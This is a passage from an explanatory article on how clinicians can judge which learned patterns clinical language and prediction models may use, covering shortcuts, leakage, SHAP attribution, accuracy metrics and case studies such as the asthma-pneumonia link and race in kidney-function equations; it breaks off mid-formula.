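# Clinician feedback on which patterns clinical language models may use

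## Clinical language models and the patterns they learn

A clinical language model is a computer program that reads or writes medical text. It learns from examples, often many thousands of past records, by picking up whatever patterns help it produce the right answer. A doctor would endorse some of these patterns, such as the link between a high fever and infection. Others are accidents of how one hospital keeps its records, but training rewards both kinds alike. Researchers have therefore begun to ask doctors, nurses and other medical professionals which patterns a model may use, and to look for ways to build their answers into it.

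Clinical language models learn from clinical notes, the free text that clinicians write as they work. An operative report describes a surgery, progress notes record a patient's condition from day to day, and a discharge summary summarizes the hospital stay for the next doctor. The same electronic record also holds structured or "tabular" data in fixed fields, such as laboratory values, drugs and diagnosis codes. Notes contain much that these fields lack, including how far the patient walked that morning and what the surgeon expects to happen next.

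### Two kinds of model

Some clinical language models make predictions from a note, returning a number or a label such as the chance that the patient will die in hospital, a billing code, or a yes or no on whether the note reports drug use. Others generate text, such as a visit note drafted from a recorded conversation, a summary of a long chart, or an answer to a doctor's question. The distinction depends on the task rather than the type of model, so a chatbot that answers only "yes" or "no" about diabetes is working as a predictor.

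*Practical Considerations For the Deployment of Clinical NLP Systems* (Lehman, 2024) lists several ways a hospital can obtain either kind of model. The hospital can train a model on clinical notes, from scratch or starting from a general model; fine-tune a general model, meaning train it further on labelled examples of the task; or prompt a large general model with instructions. A hospital that only prompts someone else's model can use feedback to change what goes into the model and what happens to its answers, but not what the model learned.

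Models that write text are now more widespread than predictive models. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded visits (73%), followed closely by predicting the course or risks of inpatients (70%). But predictive tools often run on structured data, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how many hospitals predict from notes. Doctors reported a similar difference in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

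Most experiments on feedback, however, tested models that predict outcomes. Their predictions can be scored against the recorded results, and small models take little compute to retrain after each change. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) took this typical approach in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*. They fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a small model pretrained on clinical text, on notes from 1,956 spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day.

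### How a model comes to rely on a word

Take an invented note for the same task, written on the evening of an operation:

> Lumbar fusion today. Pain controlled with tablets. Walked to the door with one nurse. Drinks two beers a week. Likely home tomorrow. (Dr K short-stay template.)

At the start of training, the model predicts poorly. The training procedure compares each prediction with what happened to the patient, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next note. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training patients went home the next day. "Walked to the door" appears in 300 patients' notes, and 120 of those patients (40%) went home. "Home tomorrow" appears in 150 patients' notes, and 135 of those patients (90%) went home. Relying on "home tomorrow" reduces the error far more, so the model comes to rely on it. The procedure does not distinguish between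 a sign of recovery, such as walking, and a surgeon's opinion about recovery, such as "home tomorrow."

Each of these links between something in the input and the model's output is a *pattern*. The phrase "home tomorrow" is also a *proxy*, an input that stands in for something else, in this case a decision the surgeon has more or less made. If the hospital wants a forecast before the surgeon decides, the phrase is also *leakage*, meaning information that would not be available when the prediction is needed, or that would already reveal the answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a less obvious case, in which a model is meant to detect sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) but its training records already show doctors starting antibiotics for it.

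The template line illustrates a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails or misleads where people mean to use the model. If Dr K operates on the fittest patients, who go home early, the template predicts well until the model moves to a hospital without Dr K. The terms "shortcut", "proxy" and "leakage" overlap, and all three apply when a model depends on "home tomorrow".

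Even a mention of alcohol can lead a model into error. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked language models to read the social history in real notes and report whether the patient used drugs. Among notes that recorded no drug use, Llama 3.1 70B, prompted without examples, wrongly reported drug use in 66% of those that documented drinking and 29% of those that did not. When the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol, the error rate in the first group fell from 66% to 55%. The mentions therefore caused part of the error, but most of the gap between the two groups remained and must have some other source.

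The same group later tested gender in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026). They gave discharge summaries to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether each of 16 diseases was present. They then changed one gender word in the prompt but left the summary as it was. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for high blood pressure. Both Llama models date from 2024 and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so these rates show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is in newer models.

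### Tracing a prediction to its words

Clinicians can object to a pattern only after someone has found it. *Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, and most of these studies do this with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP takes the model's average prediction as a baseline and divides the difference between the baseline and the actual prediction among the inputs.

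Imagine a note of three words, "Comfortable. Home tomorrow." With every word hidden the model returns 0.20, and with every word visible it returns 0.80, so there is 0.60 to share out. "Comfortable" adds 0.06 whatever else is visible. "Home" alone adds 0.10 and "tomorrow" alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.54, because the pair means much more than either word. How much credit "home" deserves thus depends on whether "tomorrow" is already there. SHAP averages over every order in which the words could appear:

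| Word | Adds, if it comes before its partner | Adds, if it comes after | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| comfortable | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| home | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| tomorrow | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The values sum to 0.60, which added to the baseline gives 0.80. A real note has too many combinations of words to try them all, so Cho and colleagues estimated the values from a sample of combinations. "Discharge" and "dc" were among the strongest contributors even under strict limits on when the notes were written.

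A SHAP value explains part of the model's prediction, but it doesn't show what makes patients recover. It also doesn't measure how much the prediction would fall if the word were deleted. Deleting "home" in the example above lowers the prediction from 0.80 to 0.46, a drop of 0.34, although the word's SHAP value is 0.22.

### Measuring how good a prediction is

Studies of feedback usually report how the model's performance changed, but "performance" can mean several different things. An example with five invented patients is enough to show them.

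| Patient | Predicted chance of going home | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | went home |
| B | 0.4 | went home |
| C | 0.6 | stayed |
| D | 0.2 | stayed |
| E | 0.1 | stayed |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The model orders five of the six such pairs here correctly and gets one wrong, B against C, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

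*Precision* and *recall* depend on a cut-off. If the hospital prepares discharge papers for everyone at 0.5 or above, it prepares them for A and C. Precision is 50%, because one of those two went home. Recall is also 50%, because the hospital prepared papers for one of the two patients who went home. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 raises recall to 100% and precision to 67%, though in larger groups raising recall usually lowers precision. Choosing the cut-off is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 10% cut-off for advanced surgery on ovarian tumours, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer.

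*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a prediction of 20% will go home, given a large enough group. The five predictions above average 0.44, close to the observed frequency of 0.40 (two of the five patients went home), but five patients are too few to judge calibration. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged. Here, that would reduce patient A's predicted chance of going home from 90% to 0.9%.

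The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the five patients is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5, or 0.156. Lower is better, and answering 50% for everybody scores 0.25. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a poorly calibrated model can have a low score, though readers often take a low score as proof of good calibration. In one of its simulations, predicted probabilities that were all ten percentage points too high scored 0.064, while exactly correct probabilities for a different simulated population scored 0.168, so Brier scores are comparable only within the same group of patients. A low score also doesn't show that a model can distinguish between patients. If one patient in ten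 has the outcome, a model that answers 10% for everyone scores 0.09.

None of these measures detects leakage, because test records taken from the same source contain the same giveaways. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, using tabular data from 180,640 patients at a Boston hospital. They predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, which staff finalise only after the patient has left or died, and reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. The codes for brain death and palliative care were among the strongest inputs. A minor scratch to the cornea also ranked high in one model, possibly because doctors record such minor injuries only when a patient is otherwise stable. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published models that predicted events within a single hospital stay, and found that 37 used that stay's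 codes as inputs. An AUROC of 0.97 may therefore be a reason for suspicion, and a fall in AUROC after clinicians remove an input may mean that the earlier score was inflated.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Suppose that at one hospital the surgeon's phrase "home tomorrow" and the phrase "walking unaided" nearly always appear in the same notes. A model that relies on "home tomorrow" and a model that relies on "walking unaided" will then score about the same on that hospital's test notes. Their scores will differ only when surgeons stop writing "home tomorrow". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this *underspecification*, meaning that one training procedure can produce many models with equally strong test results, and arbitrary details determine which one it produces.

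In one demonstration, they trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge whether one ordinary English sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. Scores varied much more on harder tests, including one in which words shared by the two sentences no longer gave away the answer, and a version's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its scores on the harder ones.

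Another demonstration used tabular hospital records without the free text. Fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury about equally well. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different models. Two models that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, so how much each one depended on hospital routine was a matter of chance. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) also describes two models trained on the same prostate cancer records that relate cancer stage to survival in different and medically implausible ways.

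Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between such models, so clinicians' judgement can help. Models that follow this judgement may be just as accurate. In a preliminary test by D'Amour and colleagues, a kidney model trained without the time of day predicted as well as one trained with it.

That will not hold for every shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues also describe an image model for skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. The ink carries real information about the diagnosis, so a model has to use it to get the best test score. But the model is meant to help before a doctor has marked the lesion.

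### Where a clinician's judgement can enter

Clinicians can apply their judgement to a model's inputs. A surgeon reading the invented note might strike out "home tomorrow" and the template line, or highlight the sentence about walking as the evidence the model should use.

Clinician feedback can also apply to the learned relationship between input and output. The clinician keeps the input but restricts how the model may use it, for instance by requiring that the predicted chance of going home never rises as pain gets worse. This is simplest when pain is recorded as a number in its own field. In free text, someone must first convert a phrase such as "pain controlled with tablets" into a value the rule can use.

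The last place clinicians can give feedback is on the output, by correcting a drafted note or picking the better of two answers. As Vallon and colleagues observe, people can usually rank two pieces of text easily, but a risk model normally returns a single number, which is hard to judge. A surgeon who sees only "0.80" cannot tell whether it came from the patient's walking or from the surgeon's own remark about tomorrow. To get useful feedback on a risk model, researchers have to show clinicians at least part of how it reached the number.

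## What makes a pattern acceptable

A surgeon who strikes a line out of a note may object to it for several unrelated reasons. The line may come too late to be of use, or reflect how the hospital keeps its records, or put some patients at a disadvantage. The question "is this pattern acceptable?" runs at least five others together:

- *Available*: does the input exist when someone needs the prediction?
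- *About the patient*: does it describe the patient, or only how staff work and keep records?
- *Portable*: does the link between input and outcome hold at other hospitals?
- *Stable under use*: will the link survive once staff act on the predictions?
- *Fair and lawful*: may a hospital treat patients differently on this basis?

A pattern can pass some of these tests and fail others. The diagnosis codes that Ramadan and colleagues studied are not available in time, although a code for brain death describes the patient exactly and would predict death at any hospital. Dr K's template is available in time, but it describes a surgeon's habits and is not portable. An engineer can fix the codes by using only what staff had entered by a certain hour, but that would not fix the template. If a clinician only marks both patterns "unacceptable", the engineer can't tell which fix each one needs.

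### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the project and reanalyses one of its datasets, which holds tabular records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. One of the project's programs produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

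Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than the average patient, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Asthma is also known on arrival, and it describes the patient rather than how the record was written. But the pattern would not hold if hospitals relied on it, because sending asthmatic patients home as "low risk" would take away the care that lowered their risk.

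Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose 95% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia go to intensive care, where 4% die, and the other 5% go home, where 24% die. The death rate in the records is the average over the care they received:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma}) = 0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.24 = 0.05$$

A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients is perfectly calibrated under current admission practice. But a doctor deciding whether to admit one of these patients needs to know the risk for those sent home, which is 24%. If the hospital trusts the model and sends them all home, deaths rise almost fivefold, and the 5% prediction becomes false.

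Clinicians therefore cannot judge a pattern like the asthma link until they know what the hospital will do with the prediction. Someone forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die next year under current care should keep the link, since the forecast would be worse without it, but someone deciding whom to admit should not. Caruana (2022) made the same point in a talk, saying the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

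The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for patients and used logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma link, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They knew ways to remove asthma from the networks too, but they worried about similar patterns that they could not see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home.

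Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model, which adds up separate risk scores for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and draws each score as a graph. The asthma link appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two links that the original project had missed. The researchers suspect the same cause, that these patients get care earlier or get more of it, but they would investigate before removing either input.

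### The hour of a blood test

A patient's record shows both the result of a blood test and when someone ordered it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, asked which better predicts whether the patient will be alive three years later. They used tabular records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of test, they built one model from the result and another from the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since any earlier test), both adjusted for age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 types of test where either improved prediction.

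Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 am test were less likely to be alive three years later (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high (91.4%) or abnormally low (93.0%) count from a 4 pm test. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient, and a normal result does not end that worry. Early-morning tests also come more often from patients staying in the hospital, but this explains only part of the difference.

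Agniel and colleagues object to treating the hour at which a test was ordered as noise, because it reflects the doctor's experience and intuition, which often appear nowhere else in the record. That is a fair reason to use the hour if the hospital wants to know how sick its patients are overall. But if the model is meant to advise the doctor who ordered the test, it would repeat the doctor's own suspicion as if it were a second opinion. A phrase such as "likely home tomorrow" in a surgeon's note has the same problem.

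Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because routines differ elsewhere. And if a hospital let the model decide who gets tested at night, a 4 am test would no longer mean that a doctor was worried.

Even researchers can mistake hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), a review of research on the body's daily rhythms, describes a 24-hour cycle in the blood glucose of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to staff measuring sicker patients more often.

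Deleting the time of the test may not be enough to remove the pattern. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) filled in every missing laboratory value with an estimate before making predictions, yet some information about which tests doctors had ordered still reached the model. Removing the time may reduce accuracy only slightly, though, as D'Amour and colleagues' preliminary test on kidney models suggested.

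### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood instead of measuring it directly. The equation they use includes age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Its most disputed pattern was added openly by researchers, not learned unnoticed by a machine. According to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025), the 2009 version of a widely used equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A white patient with an estimate of 52 would fall below 60, a common threshold for chronic kidney disease, while a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would get 60.3 and stay above it.

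In 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force of experts and patients, which in 2021 recommended removing race from the eGFR calculation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) describes how some people saw removal as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to use a yes-or-no race variable that ignores both ancestry and social circumstances. From July 2022 the US transplant network required hospitals to use the new equation when assessing candidates for a kidney, so that Black patients become eligible for referral at the same stage of disease as everyone else.

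Accuracy did not settle whether to remove race from the equation for estimating kidney function. HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* summarises validation data in which the old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in the others. The new equation, which omits race, underestimated it in Black participants and overestimated it in the others, so the errors were still unequal. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to an equation without race improved accuracy and narrowed the difference between the groups. When an input stands in for something unmeasured, adding a better measurement may help more than only removing the input.

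Which error is worse depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate that is too high can delay a Black patient's referral for a transplant. One that is too low can mean a smaller dose of chemotherapy or exclusion from a drug trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. When the race term was removed from the 2009 equation, the number of patients who would need a lower dose or be ineligible rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. For diabetes drugs, the 2025 study of the race coefficient found only a minimal effect among 300 Black patients.

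Race was available as an input, and it was stable under use because reading a kidney estimate doesn't change a patient's race. It was less portable, and the cancer review cites international guidelines that reject race in these equations because its meaning varies between places and over time. But the decisive objection was about fairness, and settling it required a national panel that included patients. A doctor reviewing a model's inputs can report that race affects the estimate, but has no special authority on whether it should.

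### Typos, spacing and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of language models, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed features of patients' messages that should have no bearing on their care. They started with 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from the website Reddit, leaving out conditions for which the patient's sex matters. They made nine altered copies of each text. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, and two made the language uncertain or "colourful", meaning more dramatic. The other five added exclamation marks, typos or extra white space, or put everything into lower case or capitals.

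GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers also asked each model the unaltered questions repeatedly and counted only the changes beyond that variation.

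On average, the advice about managing at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often after an alteration than after simple repetition. Switches towards managing at home rose by 4.6 points. In cases where the researchers had a clinician's answer, wrong switches towards managing at home rose by 4.1 points. Colourful language had the largest effect, with rises of 12.9, 6.5 and 5.9 points on the same three measures. Typos changed the answers about as often as the average alteration did, but without a clear shift towards home care. *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Zewe's news story for the university, reports a 7 to 9% rise in advice to stay at home, but that range includes changes in either direction.

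The effects also differed by sex. After the researchers inserted extra white space, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. After the researchers removed every mention of gender, gaps remained between patients whom a model predicted to be male and those it predicted to be female.

White space is an easy case because it carries no information about a patient's illness. Tone is harder to judge, because a frightened message may come from a patient in more pain, and a good doctor might take that into account. The small Llama model also wrote the uncertain and colourful versions, and some of its rewrites may have changed more than the tone, although Gourabathina and colleagues checked them by hand.

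One way to judge whether tone should matter is to see how much it sways people. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 medical students and four models on similarly altered cases, and the students' decisions changed less with gender and style than the models' did. But the students were not a firm standard, because they often disagreed with one another and their advice shifted when a case was presented as an AI-written summary or dialogue, a change that hardly affected the models. They also recommended managing at home far more often than the models, by about 37 percentage points. More advice to stay at home is therefore not harmful in itself, and the message study's 4.1-point rise in wrong advice is more worrying.

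The alterations imitate particular groups of patients. Typos and stray spaces, for example, represent people with limited English or little experience of computers. A model can therefore disadvantage these groups even if its input doesn't state who belongs to them. Lawyers use the term *disparate impact* for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on one group. Whether such a practice is also unlawful is a separate question, and the answer can change. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which the US health department no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A hospital's model could now show a pattern that its doctors consider unfair but that the department would not pursue under Title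 VI.

The table gives a verdict on each pattern for one particular use, with the asthma link entered twice.

| Pattern and use | Available | About the patient | Portable | Stable under use | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk, to forecast deaths | yes | yes | where care is similar | yes | yes |
| Asthma lowers risk, to decide admission | yes | yes | where care is similar | no | no |
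| Hour of a blood test, to advise the doctor who ordered it | yes | partly | doubtful | doubtful | depends on who gets tested |
| Race, to estimate kidney function | yes | disputed | doubtful | yes | no, according to the 2021 task force |
| White space, to advise patients | yes | no | doubtful | probably | no |

Every row passes the availability test, which is the easiest one for software to check, by comparing the time of each entry with the time of the prediction. The other columns depend on knowledge of how hospitals work, or on values.

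### The argument for asking clinicians

The case for clinician feedback rests on four premises:

1. Models learn unacceptable patterns.
2. Test accuracy does not reveal them.
3. Clinicians can recognise them.
4. Engineers can put the clinicians' judgement into the model.

There is little need for feedback if either of the first two claims is false, and feedback won't help if either of the last two is. Existing evidence is relevant to the first two, but only experiments with clinicians can test the last two.

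There is good evidence that what the first premise describes does happen. Three kinds of model learned the asthma link from the pneumonia records, and the researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. The language models in the MIT study reacted to spacing, and the one that Sakib and colleagues tested reacted to a single gender word. Telling a model to ignore such things may not work. When Sakib and colleagues told their model to rely only on clinical findings, it gave 126 fewer correct answers overall.

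It is much less certain how common such patterns are in today's models, because all the language models in these experiments are well behind those of late 2026. A stronger model may well stop reacting to stray spaces, which are irrelevant to the answer. But there is no reason to expect it to drop the asthma link, because that link is true in the records, and a model that learns more from the records will learn it better.

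The second premise holds for ordinary test scores. The readable pneumonia model still contained the asthma link when it achieved an AUROC of 0.857, the highest of the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared on that dataset. The link helped the score because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients.

In the MIT study, overall accuracy on the written messages did not change after the alterations, even though wrong advice to stay at home became more common. This can happen if wrong advice to come in becomes less common. Suppose a model wrongly tells 10 patients in 100 to stay at home and wrongly tells another 10 to come in. If an alteration changes those numbers to 14 and 6, accuracy stays at 80%, but four more patients who need care do not get it.

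A test that uses altered cases can do better. When the MIT researchers altered exam-style cases and asked the models for a diagnosis, accuracy fell by about 7 points. But someone first had to suspect that spacing and gender might matter and design a test to check, though for spacing that person did not need to be a clinician.

A sceptic might go further and argue that nobody needs to suspect shortcuts in advance, because any shortcut will lower the model's performance at a new hospital. For portability this is right. An engineer can test whether Dr K's template or the 4 am blood test works in another city by running the model on that city's records, which is better than asking a panel of doctors to guess.

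The asthma link would probably pass such a trial. Doctors generally regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so a second hospital is likely to treat these patients just as intensively, and its records would also show that they seldom die. Exposing the error from data alone would require sending asthmatic patients home and counting the deaths. Caruana (2017) notes in a set of slides that collecting the correct data for asthma would not be ethical. Late diagnosis codes would also pass wherever staff finalise them after discharge, as would an unfair pattern that is equally common everywhere. Even when the score falls, the fall doesn't identify the pattern responsible, and the new hospital may just have sicker patients or different laboratory equipment.

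Evaluation elsewhere can therefore replace clinicians on one of the five tests, but it leaves most of the work on the other four undone. The pneumonia project suggests what clinicians contribute. In the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one of the researchers remarks that nobody needs medical training to find the asthma rule odd. The researchers noticed it because that program's rules were readable, and they took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably true, and explained that such patients had probably gone straight into hospital or intensive care. That explanation showed that the rule would be dangerous for deciding whom to admit, and the doctors could give it only because someone had shown them the rule.

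## Asking clinicians which inputs should count

The pneumonia doctors could judge the asthma rule because a program had written it out in words. Most models produce nothing so readable, so researchers have to decide what to show clinicians and what to ask them. Clinicians can choose inputs before anyone trains the model, or review the inputs that a trained model relies on most. They can also estimate patients' risk themselves, and researchers can compare the estimates with the records. In other studies, clinicians highlight text, write yes-or-no questions about the patient, say whether a risk should rise or fall, or choose between two finished models.

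### Choosing inputs before training

In the simplest version, a clinician sees only a description of the task and lists the inputs that matter. For the spine patients in the invented note, a surgeon might list walking, pain and help at home. Nobody would list Dr K's template, so a model limited to the listed inputs could not use it. But the model also could not use anything the surgeon forgot to list, and a hospital record holds thousands of possible inputs.

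Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020), in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, gave their reviewers candidate inputs to assess rather than asking them to suggest their own. They wanted to predict which intensive care patients with asthma would die in hospital, using tabular records of 7,777 admissions. A program searched the records and found 753 sequences of three events: a laboratory result, then a drug or procedure, then the same laboratory test again. It noted whether the result rose, fell or stayed the same, and scored how strongly that change was associated with death.

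Three of the study's authors then reviewed the sequences by hand, asking whether the drug or procedure could conceivably affect the test result and whether the combination mattered in asthma. They kept 82 sequences, which involved 11 laboratory tests. The program's score predicted their choices poorly. Of the 20 highest-scoring sequences built around a procedure, the reviewers kept four, none of which was in the top ten.

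Models trained on the 11 tests the reviewers chose predicted death about as well as models trained on all 42 candidate tests. AUROC stayed at 0.64 for logistic regression, fell from 0.69 to 0.68 for gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees), and fell from 0.63 to 0.62 for a neural network. This could mean only that most of the 42 tests were useless, so a comparison with another small set of tests is more informative. Models trained on the 16 tests that ranked highest by purely statistical methods scored 0.60, 0.66 and 0.61. The reviewers' tests did slightly better with all three types of model, so the reviewers probably knew something that the ranking did not capture.

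It is unclear whether the review removed any bad patterns. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so the results would not have shown a gain in portability. The reviewers assessed only laboratory sequences, and they judged only whether each was relevant to asthma, which is a narrower question than whether a model should use it. The researchers later added age, race and sex, which raised the AUROC of logistic regression on the 11 tests from 0.64 to 0.72, but the reviewers did not assess race.

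### Reviewing a trained model's strongest inputs

A review after training is shorter, because clinicians look only at the inputs the model uses most. *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes models built to find patients for research or clinical trials who had ovarian cancer, lung cancer, severe weight loss from cancer, or kidney disease caused by lupus. Billing codes miss many such patients.

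A language program first extracted a list of findings, such as weight loss or skin rash, from each discharge summary. It also recognised indirect wording, counting "BP of 140/90" as high blood pressure. The researchers added 17 measurements from the structured record. Three clinicians agreed on the correct diagnosis for about 200 records per disease, half for training and half for testing. Software then trained a model for each disease.

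The researchers then picked out the inputs with the largest SHAP values and asked the clinicians whether each was clinically relevant to the disease. They deleted the irrelevant inputs, retrained the model and sent the clinicians a new list. The model's performance usually stabilized within three rounds.

The finished models beat billing codes on all four diseases. For ovarian cancer, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) was 0.90, against 0.81 for the codes. Zhang and colleagues credit the clinicians' involvement with improving accuracy, but they did not compare the models with versions that skipped the review of inputs, so other parts of the workflow could explain the gain. Using the notes clearly helped, since a model restricted to the 17 measurements scored only 0.72.

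The strongest inputs for ovarian cancer included "ovarian neoplasm" (a tumour of the ovary), fluid in the abdomen and a pelvic mass. Any doctor would call these relevant. "Ovarian neoplasm" is close to the diagnosis, which is fine when the task is to find patients who already have the disease. But Zhang and colleagues also propose using the workflow to predict diseases early, and there the phrase could be leakage. A clinician asked only about relevance would still approve it, so the researchers would have to ask whether anyone would know this when the prediction is needed.

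A list of inputs is also harder to judge when the model reads raw text, because the strongest inputs are single words, like the "discharge" and "dc" that Cho and colleagues found in their spine model. "Discharge" could mean a plan to go home or fluid leaking from a wound, and a clinician cannot tell which without seeing the sentences it came from.

### Ranking groups of patients by risk

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, asked clinicians for their own estimates without showing them the model's. They used tabular records of 24,508 intensive care cases from one Boston hospital, with 17 inputs, to predict death in hospital. The method has four steps:

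1. A program called RuleFit builds many small decision trees, turns the paths through them into if-then rules, and keeps the rules that help to predict death. It kept 126. A rule of this kind might pick out patients over 75 with very low blood pressure and a poor coma score.
2. Clinicians see the typical values for each rule's group of patients next to the values for all patients. They rate how belonging to the group changes the risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They do not see how many patients in the group died.
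3. The researchers rank the 126 groups by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate. The difference between a group's two ranks measures how far the clinicians and the records disagree.
4. The researchers retrain the model so that it relies less on rules with large differences.

Fifteen hospital and intensive care clinicians took part. Each was paid $100, and they took 41 minutes on average, for a total of about ten hours and $1,500. Having them read thousands of individual cases would have taken far more time and money.

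The groups that clinicians rated as riskier generally had higher death rates. The researchers then investigated the rules with the largest disagreements, and two of these led them to faults in the data.

One case involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how responsive a patient is. Clinicians rated a group with very low scores as high risk, but fewer of these patients died than the ratings implied. The database had given the lowest possible score to patients on a breathing tube because staff could not assess their responsiveness. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

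The other fault involved a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, for which a high value is healthy. Clinicians rated groups with high values as low risk, but more of these patients died than the clinicians expected. The value was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled each gap with the average. Of the patients with missing values, 94% had no breathing tube, so a value clearly above the average had become a sign that the patient had one, and the model was using it that way. Among patients with such values, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

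This oxygen measure was the most important input for predicting both death and how clinicians would rate a group. A clinician who saw it at the top of a SHAP list would surely have kept it. The problem became apparent only because the clinicians had to judge how risky the patients were, not just whether oxygen mattered.

Some of the disagreements came from mistakes by the clinicians. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 whose other measurements were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood, both known warning signs. A large difference between the ranks therefore shows that something is wrong, but researchers still have to find the cause. To explain the coma scores, they had to write to the team that maintained the database and reconstruct which patients had been on a breathing tube.

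The general form of the method adds a penalty to the usual measure of error when the model is retrained:

$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda \sum_{k} \frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k}\,|c_k|$$

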